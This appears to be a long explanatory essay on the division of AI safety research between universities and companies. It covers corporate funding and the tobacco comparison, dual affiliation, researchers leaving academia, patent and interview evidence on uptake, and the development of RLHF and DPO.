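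Some universities ended up studying different topics because they couldn't afford to work on the popular ones. Ahmed and Wahed analysed the wording of papers from one major conference between 2012 and 2018 and found that lower-ranked universities concentrated on older techniques that need less computing power, such as support vector machines. This research is useful because plenty of ordinary software still uses these techniques, but it is unlikely to reveal much about whether a language model will lie to its users.

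Most academics who study language processing use models that companies built. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, took a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference in the field. They found that 87 of the papers, including 43 of the 50 with only academic authors, used at least one pre-trained model, meaning one already trained on a large body of data. Nearly all of these models came from industry. Academics who wanted full separation would therefore have to give them up or find public money to train their own.

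Using companies' models keeps academic work relevant only up to a point, because companies don't release everything. Stanford HAI found that the most capable systems are the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold the size of their models and training datasets. A university group might work for a year to explain a failure in an open-weight model and then have no way to check whether the newest private model fails in the same way. Yue (2023), writing about researchers who hold both academic and industrial posts, points out that companies can offer academics technical problems they might otherwise never hear about. Complete separation would cut off that source of problems, and it could make academic results harder for companies to use. Cohen and Levinthal's theory implies that engineers will struggle with findings far from what they already know.

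The AAAI proposition combines two reasons a company might ignore a question. The company may not have the kind of system the question is about, or it may have one but gain nothing from the answer. A university that looks for questions of the second kind can study deployed systems without duplicating company research. DeDeo's question about social media is an example, since it concerns a product billions of people use. Questions about systems that don't exist yet are riskier but sometimes worth pursuing. For example, people wrote about AI that hides its aims long before any model could do so, and their work gave today's testers something to look for.

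### The freedom to find fault

Saurabh Bagchi, a professor of computer engineering at Purdue University, argues for independence in *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?*, a two-part essay for Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine. He concedes that industry has advantages in computing power, data and pay, but argues that universities can partly make up for each. Academics can't realistically train a large model from scratch, but Meta, Google and Mistral have released models that anyone can adapt at a fraction of the cost. Adapting a model also takes much less data than training one, and public datasets supply some of it. Academic salaries in AI have risen, and universities get a steady flow of talented students who will accept low pay for a few years to learn.

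Bagchi mainly argues that academics don't wear a "muzzle". He writes that companies forbid their staff, explicitly or by implication, from finding fault with the products that earn the money. Academics can look for those flaws and announce what they find, and they build their reputations by doing so. He mentions Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left Google DeepMind in 2025. Hinton's case supports the argument well, but Carlini's is weaker because he went to Anthropic, another AI company.

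The claim about employees is too strong as a general rule. Anthropic pays outsiders to break its safeguards, and its own staff built an automated system to do the same. A company has good reason to find a weakness before a criminal does. The bigger difference is who decides whether the public hears about it. Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who joined Facebook's AI laboratory in 2018, told Axios that Facebook didn't stop its researchers from publishing results that reflected badly on the company. But Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* says that, over the past decade, employees at platforms such as Facebook and YouTube alleged, or leaked evidence, that research on harm to users had been kept private. Both accounts could be true, since a company may be willing to publish a paper on computer vision but much more reluctant to publish one showing that its main product hurts people.

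Bagchi doesn't want academics and companies to ignore each other. He relies on companies for the models he studies, and he says that academics nearly always need industry's cooperation to get a fix into real software. His argument supports the freedom to publish but not separate research topics, because companies have a very immediate interest in the holes in their own products. He is less consistent about shared staff. He warns that people with a company affiliation often can't speak freely about that company's weaknesses, but he also cites part-time company posts as a reason not to exaggerate academic poverty. A security researcher who takes such a post for the extra income could lose the freedom that Bagchi values most.

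Even academics who take no company money may hold back. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told the same reporter that knowing companies are hiring can narrow what people study and what policies they recommend. He said most people on the floor of his former MIT office had some idea of a future at Anthropic. In May 2026, Casper announced that he would never work for a Big Tech company. He said a friend on Capitol Hill had prompted this by telling him that lawmakers prefer experts with some link to industry. If the friend is right, Casper's independence may make him less welcome in Congress, though it may also make him more credible to other researchers. Universities can't do much about the pull of future jobs unless they ask everyone to make the same promise.

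### The comparison with tobacco

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) made the harshest argument against company funding by comparing technology companies with the tobacco industry. Aitken and colleagues, who include Mohamed Abdalla, write that the comparison drew on the ways cigarette makers had protected their financial and political interests at the expense of public health and sound science. In December 2020, Fortune's *A.I. needs to get real* had already reported on a workshop paper that likened Big Tech's involvement in AI ethics to tobacco companies' funding of bogus research on smoking. By then, some researchers were so suspicious that they said they would stop reviewing papers by people at Google.

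In 1954, soon after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the cigarette companies set up a committee to fund research. It paid real scientists, many of whom studied other aspects of disease, and it helped the companies present the question of smoking as unsettled. They didn't need to fake results. A technology company could similarly influence safety research by funding the questions it finds comfortable. The field might then neglect something important even if every paper were honest.

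AI companies differ greatly from cigarette companies, though. Accurate research on lung cancer could only hurt cigarette sales, but an AI company needs accurate research on at least some failures, because customers will leave if its agent keeps deleting their files. AI executives also discuss the dangers of their products in public, whereas cigarette makers spent decades denying theirs. Dario Amodei, for example, describes what today's models have taught researchers about how AI can go wrong. A company can still direct attention towards the dangers it is best placed to study, but that is different from denying that dangers exist.

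The AI case is also more worrying because companies control access to their models. Doctors linked smoking to cancer by comparing smokers with other people, and no cigarette company could stop them. But researchers who want to examine the inside of a private frontier model need its owner's permission, even if they take no company funding. The tobacco comparison therefore overemphasizes funding relative to access.

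It is also very hard to show that funding has corrupted a field. Aitken and colleagues define corporate capture as private industry using its influence to affect policy, media coverage, or the direction and findings of research. They say that proving it requires either evidence of intent, which often comes out only in lawsuits, or some way of knowing what researchers would have done without the company. Their survey measured how much researchers rely on industry's models, datasets and earlier results. They say heavy reliance often occurs alongside capture but doesn't prove it.

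The older evidence on industry funding is mixed. Aitken and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby as showing that academics with industry money publish more and can pursue more novel topics. Ahmed and Wahed cite the same study as showing that the money pushes academics towards applied work. They also mention a 2010 study by Evans in which industry encouraged more exploratory and speculative research. Neither study was about today's AI companies, and a small grant for work on translation probably has a different effect from a large one for work on the sponsor's own safety record.

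Refusing to review a company's papers seems a poor remedy. It punishes good research along with bad, and it leaves the reviewing to people who are less sceptical. Requiring evidence that others can check would work better. In Aitken and colleagues' sample, 94% of the academic papers came with public code, compared with 75% of those with an industry author. A reader who can rerun an experiment has less need to worry about who paid for it, although rerunning it won't reveal which experiments the sponsor declined to fund.

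### What universities reward

Universities have their own incentives, which can distort safety research even when no company is involved. Academics need grants, and Axios describes chasing them as a huge drain on their time. Government funders have their own priorities too, as did the Department of Defense, which provided much of the early American funding for university AI research.

Academics also need publications, and reviewers like novelty. Bagchi says that academics build reputations by finding vulnerabilities, which is useful up to a point. A clever new attack on a chatbot makes a more exciting paper than repeating last year's attacks on this year's model or maintaining a defence for five years. But the duller work may do more for the people who use the chatbot, and a company that has promised customers a reliable service has a stronger reason to pay for it.

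Many reviewers also favor high benchmark scores. Aitken and colleagues quote earlier interviews in which language researchers agreed that better benchmark results were the only results reviewers accepted without further justification. If companies were the reason researchers chase records, purely academic papers should claim fewer of them. In the EMNLP sample, the 50 purely academic papers made 36 claims to a record score, outright or with some restriction (72 per 100 papers), and the 44 papers with an industry author made 33 (75 per 100), which is almost the same rate. Academics might chase records partly because companies made benchmarks so prominent, but they now do it on their own.

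Sam Work notes the historian Steven Shapin's argument that science has never been free of concerns about money. Keeping companies out of universities would remove one source of bias but leave several others. Separation may still be worthwhile for some research, because academic and commercial biases differ. A professor who wants a dramatic result and a company that wants a reassuring one are unlikely to make the same mistake, and each has a reason to check the other's work.

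### One researcher with two employers

Dual affiliation became a subject of public dispute in 2018. By then, Facebook had hired at least a dozen AI researchers who kept their university posts. Computer science professors Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros criticized the arrangement in a blog post called "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". According to Axios, they argued that it harms students and holds back research and innovation.

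Students suffer when their professor spends most of the week at a company. Yann LeCun spent 80% of his time at Facebook as its chief AI scientist, which left one day in a five-day week for New York University. In one eight-hour day, a professor with five doctoral students could give each of them just over an hour and a half, if she taught no classes and went to no meetings. AI100 also raises the question of who owns a student's ideas when a company partly owns the professor's work. A student may find it hard to object, since the professor also writes the student's references.

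LeCun was the best-known defender of dual affiliation. He told NYU's Center for Data Science that he could do academic-style research at the university and lead projects better suited to industry at Facebook. Defenders of the arrangement accept that universities and companies are good at different things, and conclude that the same person should be able to do both kinds of research. Malik, who also spent most of his time at Facebook while still advising students at Berkeley, said the company's researchers were free to choose their own topics. Axios points out that corporate laboratories also offer plentiful data and computing power. Facebook said it avoided hiring too many people from any one department.

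The comparison also depends on what a professor would do otherwise. Students lose four days a week if the professor would otherwise work full-time at the university, but gain one if the professor would otherwise leave for a company altogether. Recht, Forsyth and Efros's objection is strongest in the first case, and LeCun's defence in the second. LeCun left Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2025 and now chairs another company, AMI Labs. Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun* still lists him as a professor at NYU, though few professors have his bargaining power.

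Oren Etzioni, who then ran the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, suggested an even split between the two employers. That would help the students but wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because a half-time employee can still lose half a salary. Banning joint posts wouldn't remove every conflict either. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a University of Cambridge researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, passed data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles to the political consultancy's parent company. After the scandal, Matthews (2018) asked in *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?* whether formal joint positions might be a more defensible way for universities and technology companies to work together. Such positions would at least make the relationship visible to both employers.

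In safety research, the seriousness of a conflict of interest depends heavily on the topic. A professor who works part-time at OpenAI can probably study the mathematics of neural networks without much trouble. It would be far more awkward for her to publish a university study concluding that OpenAI's newest model was safe. Her university could let her keep both jobs but bar her from evaluating OpenAI's models, much as journals ask reviewers to step aside when a paper comes from a close colleague.

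## What changes when researchers move from universities to companies

Some researchers work for both a university and a company, but others leave academia altogether. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens to those who leave. It followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021. Earlier studies mostly tracked people through their papers, but researchers who join companies often stop publishing and so drop out of the data.

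### How the study followed 42,000 people

Akcigit and colleagues started with Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers. They counted people as AI researchers if the field they published in most often was AI or one of six related fields, such as computer vision. They then looked for the same people in confidential US Census Bureau records, which list workers' employers and earnings. They searched for people with the author's name within 50 miles of the author's institution. Several people called David Smith may live near a big university, so they used job records to find the one who had worked there within two years of the paper. This identified the author in 63% of cases.

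The study defines "industry" broadly, as any employer outside higher education, so the term includes hospitals and would include a nonprofit such as METR. It also counts people as researchers from their first paper onward, so someone who published mainly on AI as a student and now writes payment software still counts as an AI researcher in industry.

To estimate the effect of leaving academia, Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left with people who moved between academic jobs. The academic movers were a fairer comparison than people who stayed put, because people who change jobs usually get a raise wherever they go. For moves between 2004 and 2018, the researchers compared how much each group's papers, patents and pay changed, accounting for field, age and year.

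### Where AI researchers work and what they earn

Industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. The number of academic AI researchers in the data also grew, roughly tripling from about 3,800 at the start of the period to 12,000 around 2020, but the number in industry grew more than sixfold, from 3,500 to 22,500. Industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%, so many industry researchers must publish little or nothing.

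At the threshold of the top 1% of earners, the pay gap between AI researchers in industry and academia grew from $294,000 in 2001 to about $1.5 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. Industry pay at that level rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, while academic pay rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The true gap is probably larger because the records leave out unexercised stock options. Average academic pay in AI fell by 22% after inflation, but Akcigit and colleagues think this probably reflects a growing number of doctoral students and part-time teachers rather than pay cuts for professors.

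The share of AI researchers leaving academia each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, the rate reached 6.6% in 2021, about six times the rate for older researchers. At that rate, about half of a group of young academics would leave within ten years if none returned. But the under-40 group includes doctoral students who finish their degrees and take their first job, so some of these departures are ordinary moves from study to work.

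Akcigit and colleagues also found that, after 2017, more young researchers moved to firms that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. The annual rate rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while moves to newer or smaller firms stayed flat. They connect this with the Transformer, which suited companies with plenty of data and computing power. That is plausible, but Google turned 20 in 2018, so part of the increase may come from Google moving into the older group.

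These figures describe what happened to the whole group. They don't show why people left or what leaving did to their work.

### What researchers produce after they leave

By the third year after a move, researchers who had left universities for companies published about 65% fewer papers a year than those who had moved within academia. They also received 530% more patents and earned 63% more.

Patents rose by a large percentage because the researchers who left universities had hardly any to begin with. Before moving, they averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year, so 100 of them would have produced about 209 papers and 6 patents. Applying the study's percentage changes gives about 74 papers and 38 patents a year after the move, a loss of 135 papers and a gain of 32 patents. Most would still receive no patent in a typical year, since the share who did rose only from 4% to about 10%.

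The estimated 530% increase in patenting is also very rough. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 120% to 1,700%, whereas the interval for papers is a fall of 57% to 71%. We can still be fairly confident that patenting at least doubled.

These changes can be attributed to leaving only if the leavers would otherwise have followed the same path as the academic movers. The two groups had similar trends in the years before they moved, but the academic movers published 3.39 papers a year, against 2.09 for the leavers. The leavers' typical pay was also more than a third lower, which suggests that many of them were at an earlier stage of their careers. A postdoctoral researcher who has tired of writing papers, or failed to get a professorship, may leave for that reason, and might have published less in the next three years even at a university. This is unlikely to explain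 all of the 65% fall, but it could explain some of it.

Counting papers and patents also misses some important work. An engineer who fixes a dangerous flaw in a model may produce neither, and patents are a particularly poor measure of safety work. Akcigit and colleagues cite research by Jurowetzki and others, which found that academics who moved to industry later produced less novel work. This is worrying for anyone who hopes companies will give researchers the resources to try something new.

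The biggest limitation of this evidence is its age. The 68% figure stops in 2019, and the yearly figures on pay and departures end in 2021. The comparison of leavers with academic movers covers no moves after 2018, three years before Anthropic was founded and four before ChatGPT was released. The market has changed a lot since then. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) reported high six-figure and even seven-figure salaries for new PhDs. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes an offer Meta reportedly made to one researcher of $250 million over four years.

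The drop in publishing could be larger today, because companies have become more secretive about their best models. It could also be smaller for safety researchers, since some companies publish a lot of safety work. The study didn't separate safety research from other AI research, so its results can't settle this.

### What students lose when professors leave

A professor who leaves also stops teaching. Gofman and Jin (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* that after AI professors left, students from the affected universities founded fewer AI companies and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the departing professors had tenure, came from top universities or worked on deep learning, the method behind today's language models. Gofman and Jin counted 211 departures from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 to jobs in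 industry and 62 to found start-ups, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*.

Gofman and Jin think the most consistent explanation is that students learned less about AI. Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, an account of the research from Gofman's university, reports that the effect was strongest when the professor had left before the students enrolled. Professors are unlikely to recruit students they never met, so this finding weakens the alternative explanation that they took their best students with them, leaving fewer to start companies. The same pattern could appear if ambitious students chose other universities once a famous professor had gone. Some start-ups would then have moved elsewhere rather than disappeared.

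Doctoral students suffered most when professors left, which matters for safety research because they do much of the work in university laboratories and later train others. Start-ups are an imperfect measure of this harm, because founding a company requires money and a tolerance for risk as well as knowledge, and a student who never founds one may still become an excellent researcher. But if losing a professor makes students less able to build AI products, it probably also makes them less able to study how those products fail.

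Departures to companies are only one reason universities are short of AI teachers. Inside Higher Ed notes that Uber hired 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre in 2015, including its director, but it also covers a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The report found that AI experts were still interested in academic careers, and that universities hadn't hired enough of them to keep up with student demand. If so, universities could replace many of the people they lose by creating more posts.

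To replace researchers who leave for companies, universities would need to persuade more new graduates to stay. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿, cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that 41.6% of new AI PhDs went into academia and 40.9% into industry in 2011. By 2022, only 20% went into academia. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer people, because the number of graduates can grow, and the Census data show academic AI growing at least until about 2020. Universities may find it harder to replace their best people than to fill posts. Schneier cites a model by Jurowetzki and colleagues in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This compares two extreme groups, but it suggests that companies are hiring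 many of the people who would have become the next generation of leading professors.

### How many come back

Universities could gain if researchers spent a few years at a company and then returned. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes this as the ideal cycle, in which professors bring industry experience back to the classroom, but he doubts it will last. Zhang (张), in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information, writes that Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there. Gonzalez said that with industry's resources available to him, he would find it very hard to go back to working with graduate students who had very little equipment.

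The Census data partly support him. About 70% of the researchers who left academia were still in industry within five years. "Industry" covered nearly every employer outside academia, so many of the remaining 30% had probably returned to universities, though some may have left the country or stopped working. A return rate near 30% would be substantial. But the comparison of papers and patents included only people who stayed out of academia for at least four years, so it can't show whether those who return start publishing again or whether their students benefit.

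It is too early to know how the latest departures will turn out. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) reports that two professors at Stanford's business school, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones, will be away this year. A dean can't hire a permanent replacement for someone on leave, so a professor who takes leave and then resigns may leave students worse off than one who resigns immediately.

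### Who will understand AI well enough to govern it

Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, argue that society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what AI companies build. They call the growing concentration of knowledge inside those companies the "Silicon Tower". Employees there use models months ahead of those available to the public, and the median OpenAI researcher has AI agents that do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. Some of their friends and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Texas have already left.

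*Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that between May and July 2026 Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs. A government that wants to know whether AI will put accountants out of work now has three fewer independent experts to ask. The professors can still publish research, but their employers have a large financial interest in what they find.

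If the most important knowledge exists only inside companies, an economist who turns down a job at one keeps her independence but doesn't see the newest models. Governing AI well requires some people who know what is happening inside the companies and others who don't depend on them, and it is hard for one person to be both.

The opposite view is that researchers are more useful where they can change the systems. Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, joined Google in 2013, bringing the image-recognition work that had just transformed the field. Cohen and Levinthal's theory suggests that hiring academics also helps a company understand and use what universities publish.

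Leaving a university can also add to safety research. Tiku reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, announced minutes after winning the highest prize in mathematics that he would join OpenAI's safety division. His move may have brought safety research someone who would never otherwise have worked on it, though mathematics lost a professor. According to 爱范儿, Anca Dragan of Berkeley went to Google DeepMind for the data, computing power and budget that she said frontier safety research needs. Her work might have been much more limited if she had stayed at Berkeley.

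Her reasons also show why universities can't keep everyone by raising salaries. Schneier thinks they should raise pay for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers and offer more intellectual freedom, rather than try to match companies' offers to stars. Raising junior pay makes sense because younger researchers are the most likely to leave. Researchers also value freedom. Schneier cites evidence that industry jobs that allow publication can attract people at salaries about 20% lower than jobs that forbid it. But a researcher who gets a 63% raise by moving to a company and gives up 20% of the new salary to be able to publish still earns 30% more than before, and may have a thousand times as many processors to work with.

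## How far research findings reach AI products

University researchers can change AI products if companies use what they publish. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because companies seldom announce which papers they used to build a model. Researchers have studied the question by counting citations in patents, interviewing the staff who build AI systems, and tracing individual methods from first paper to product. Of these approaches, counting patent citations has found the least evidence that academic work reaches products.

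### Patents that cite responsible AI research

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) provides the largest body of evidence. It covers "responsible AI", meaning research on the ethical and social implications of AI, which partly overlaps with safety research. Responsible AI also includes work on human rights and the environmental impact of computing, and the study may miss technical alignment work that appears at general AI conferences.

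The researchers collected about 680,000 peer-reviewed papers published between 2010 and 2022 by 1,771 companies that held at least one American AI patent. For comparison, they collected 5.3 million papers from 100 leading universities. Because there were too many papers to read, they trained a program to identify those about responsible AI. They used 7,355 example papers, including 930 on responsible AI from three conferences on the subject. The program combined two scores for each paper, one based on its abstract (weighted 70%) and one based on its title and the name of the journal or conference (30%). Papers with a combined score above 50% counted as responsible AI.

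The classifier was right 92.4% of the time when the researchers checked 500 papers by hand. A keyword search and a language model produced the same overall pattern, which is more reassuring because accuracy is a weak test for such a rare category.

Of the 1,771 companies, 519 had published some AI research, and only 34.5% of those (about 179) had published at least one responsible AI paper in the 13 years. A few large companies were much more active. IBM, Google and Microsoft published responsible AI research at rates similar to those of elite universities, and half of the 50 most-cited papers at the three conferences had an industry author. Ahmed and colleagues also found that companies tended to publish on certain topics after academics had introduced them, which suggests that university ideas do reach company researchers.

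To see whether research findings reach products, Ahmed and colleagues searched 32.7 million citations from American patents to research papers. They reasoned that companies often cite the papers they build on. For example, IBM's patent on detecting unintended bias in chatbots cites several responsible AI papers. The table gives the number of papers from 2010 to 2022 that at least one patent cited.

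| Subject of the cited paper | Papers with a company author | Papers with a university author |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | 88 | 396 |
| Conventional AI | 7,532 | 15,236 |
| Not about AI | 26,970 | 140,508 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that companies rarely draw on responsible AI research when they commercialise AI. The raw counts exaggerate this, though, because there are far fewer responsible AI papers to cite. The study uses a reference ratio of 2.5 responsible AI papers for every 100 conventional ones. At that ratio, patents that cite 15,236 conventional papers from universities would also cite about 381 responsible AI papers, and the actual number is 396. For company papers, the same calculation gives 188, but the actual number is 88.

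This is only a rough check. The true ratio is generally lower than 2.5% at leading companies, which would shrink the shortfall in their column. The patent analysis also included papers found by keyword, which Ahmed and colleagues say caused a slight overcount. But it is quite possible that university research on responsible AI is scarce, and that inventors use it about as readily as other AI research.

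In a narrower search of 141,770 patents specifically on AI, Ahmed and colleagues found citations to only 3 responsible AI papers from companies and 17 from universities, compared with 1,438 and 1,949 conventional AI papers. But the patents end in 2018, the first year for which the study has any papers from the three responsible AI conferences, so hardly any of the patents could have cited those papers.

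Patents also miss much safety research. A company that removes dangerous text from its training data or adds a test before release has usually invented nothing it would want to patent. The main sample excludes companies with no AI patents, however much safety research they do. The papers stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and recent ones have had little time to collect patent citations because patents take years to approve. Patent citations can also overstate how much research reaches the market, because many patents never become products.

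IBM, Microsoft and Google published the most responsible AI research and also cited such research most in their patents. This bears on how companies should organise research, because it fits Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity, which is that doing its own research helps a company use research done elsewhere. But these companies are very large and file a lot of patents across many fields, so size might explain the pattern just as well.

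### What staff at AI companies report

Research can also reach a product through free software, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, a toolkit with more than 70 measures of whether a model treats groups of people differently. Finding out whether companies use such tools requires asking their staff. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies that did this, published between 2019 and August 2025.

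Studies have found that companies' use of research tools has grown considerably. In studies from before 2022, many staff had never heard of fairness toolkits until the researchers showed them one. From 2023 onwards, staff were often already using the toolkits and adapting them to their own products. They were doing the same with SHAP and LIME, two methods developed at the University of Washington for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's output. Companies had also turned some voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists and audits.

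Most of this evidence comes from comparing different people at different times, which can be misleading. Companies have created more jobs in responsible AI, so recent studies may have interviewed more people whose job is to use these tools. One study avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. The participants reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, though that doesn't necessarily mean using a particular tool.

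More than 100 of the 161 papers describe tools or guidelines as too abstract for the work people actually do. If a bank uses a model to approve loans, a standard fairness toolkit can compare how often the model rejects men and women with similar records. But a team building a chatbot has no approvals or rejections to count. It may want to know whether the chatbot becomes manipulative after twenty messages, which the toolkit can't measure. Most toolkits also check a model's final outputs, so they give little help to a team whose problem began when contractors labelled the training data.

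Staff also misuse the tools. In one study, participants tried to remove sex bias by deleting the column for sex, which often fails because a model can infer sex from other information, such as a person's job. In another, many participants ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Both cases would count as successes in a survey that measured only whether these companies used a fairness toolkit. More than 120 of the papers report that staff lack the expertise or training for this work, and a similar number report that employers give it too little support.

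Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are useful for learning why people don't use a tool, but not for learning whether it makes a product fairer. The number of papers that mention a problem also doesn't show what share of companies have it, since researchers may repeatedly ask about the same well-known problems.

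Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft created Fairlearn, one of the toolkits whose spread the review treats as progress. The review is still critical of companies, describing teams with too few people and too little time, and managers who resist safety work that would delay a launch.

Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, such as models that predict whether a borrower will repay, and this is the bigger limitation for this subject. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic and the other frontier companies because nobody knows how well the findings apply there. The best evidence for those companies is the history of particular methods.

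### Human feedback, from simulated robots to ChatGPT

RLHF, the method of training a model on people's judgments, is the clearest case of alignment research reaching a product. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train AI systems on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily specify. A good backflip is hard to define with a formula, but anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Two of the six authors listed OpenAI as their employer and three listed DeepMind. OpenAI was still a nonprofit then and did not sell a chatbot.

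In their method, a person watches two clips of a second or two each and picks one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the AI system trains to get a high score from the reward model. If the two clips get scores of *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂).

In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula that converts the difference between two options' scores into the chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. Chess ratings work in much the same way. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) applied the formula to people's choices between pairs of video clips, and the method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

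Christiano and colleagues say they followed the basic approach of two academic groups, Akrour and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues, who had trained simpler systems on real or simulated human preferences. They describe their own contribution as making the approach work with deep learning on much harder tasks. The method had therefore moved from universities to industrial laboratories before it was used in a product.

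OpenAI then applied it to language, first for summarising text and later for following instructions. Its GPT-3 model had learned to continue text from the internet, which isn't what most users want. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. The model might respond with similar requests about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang.

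Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did their work at OpenAI and trained GPT-3 further in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
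3. The model practised on another 31,000 prompts and learned to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This step used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The contractors preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. They also preferred the answers of a version of the new model, InstructGPT, with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-size GPT-3. In tasks that required using only information from a given text, InstructGPT added information that wasn't there 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

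The extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the first step and 60 for the final model, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. *Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview for engineers, notes that these figures leave out the cost of people's judgments. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, which a well-funded company can afford much more easily than a doctoral student can.

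On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that InstructGPT had become the default for customers who used its models in their own software. This came four years and seven months after the 2017 paper, and the company said it was the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product. In its launch post for ChatGPT that November, OpenAI (2022) said it had trained the model with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in data collection.

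The researchers also learned from the product. Most of InstructGPT's training prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and about 57% of the prompts in the ranking data were requests to write something or to brainstorm. Ouyang and colleagues also trained two other versions of GPT-3, each on a public collection of language tasks (FLAN or T0). On customers' prompts, both did slightly worse than a model trained only to imitate the contractors' answers. A university group could have invented every part of the method and still trained its model on the wrong tasks, without customers to learn from. This supports Google's old argument for doing research on real systems with real users.

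InstructGPT was much more useful than GPT-3, but its safety gains were uneven. It was no less biased. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when users asked it to be respectful, but was more toxic when they asked it to be toxic. OpenAI released it anyway and acknowledged that it was far from fully safe.

### A simpler method from Stanford

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was awkward to run because developers had to train several models and keep generating new answers throughout the last step, which could easily become unstable. The Stanford paper *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

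It begins with the goal that RLHF already had, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the original model, called the reference model. Let π_ref(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the reference model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the reward for that answer. The best possible model then gives the answer with probability

π(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) · e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*).

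The number β sets how strongly the training holds the model to the reference, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing *Z*(*x*) means adding up a term for every possible answer, which is far too expensive. But Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation to give the reward instead:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β ln[π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)] + β ln *Z*(*x*).

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) is the same for both and cancels out. The formula then predicts people's preferences using only the probabilities from the two language models. This lets developers train directly on pairs of answers, making the one people chose more likely and the one they rejected less likely.

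Suppose β is 0.1, and the new model makes the chosen answer 100 times as likely as the reference model did and the rejected answer one hundredth as likely. The difference in reward is 0.1 × ln 10,000, about 0.92, so the model predicts a 72% chance that a person would prefer the chosen answer. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model write incoherent text.

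In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When human volunteers compared the two methods, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. These gains are modest, and the largest model had only 6 billion parameters. For an engineer, the more attractive result was that DPO matched or beat PPO with much less work and almost no tuning.

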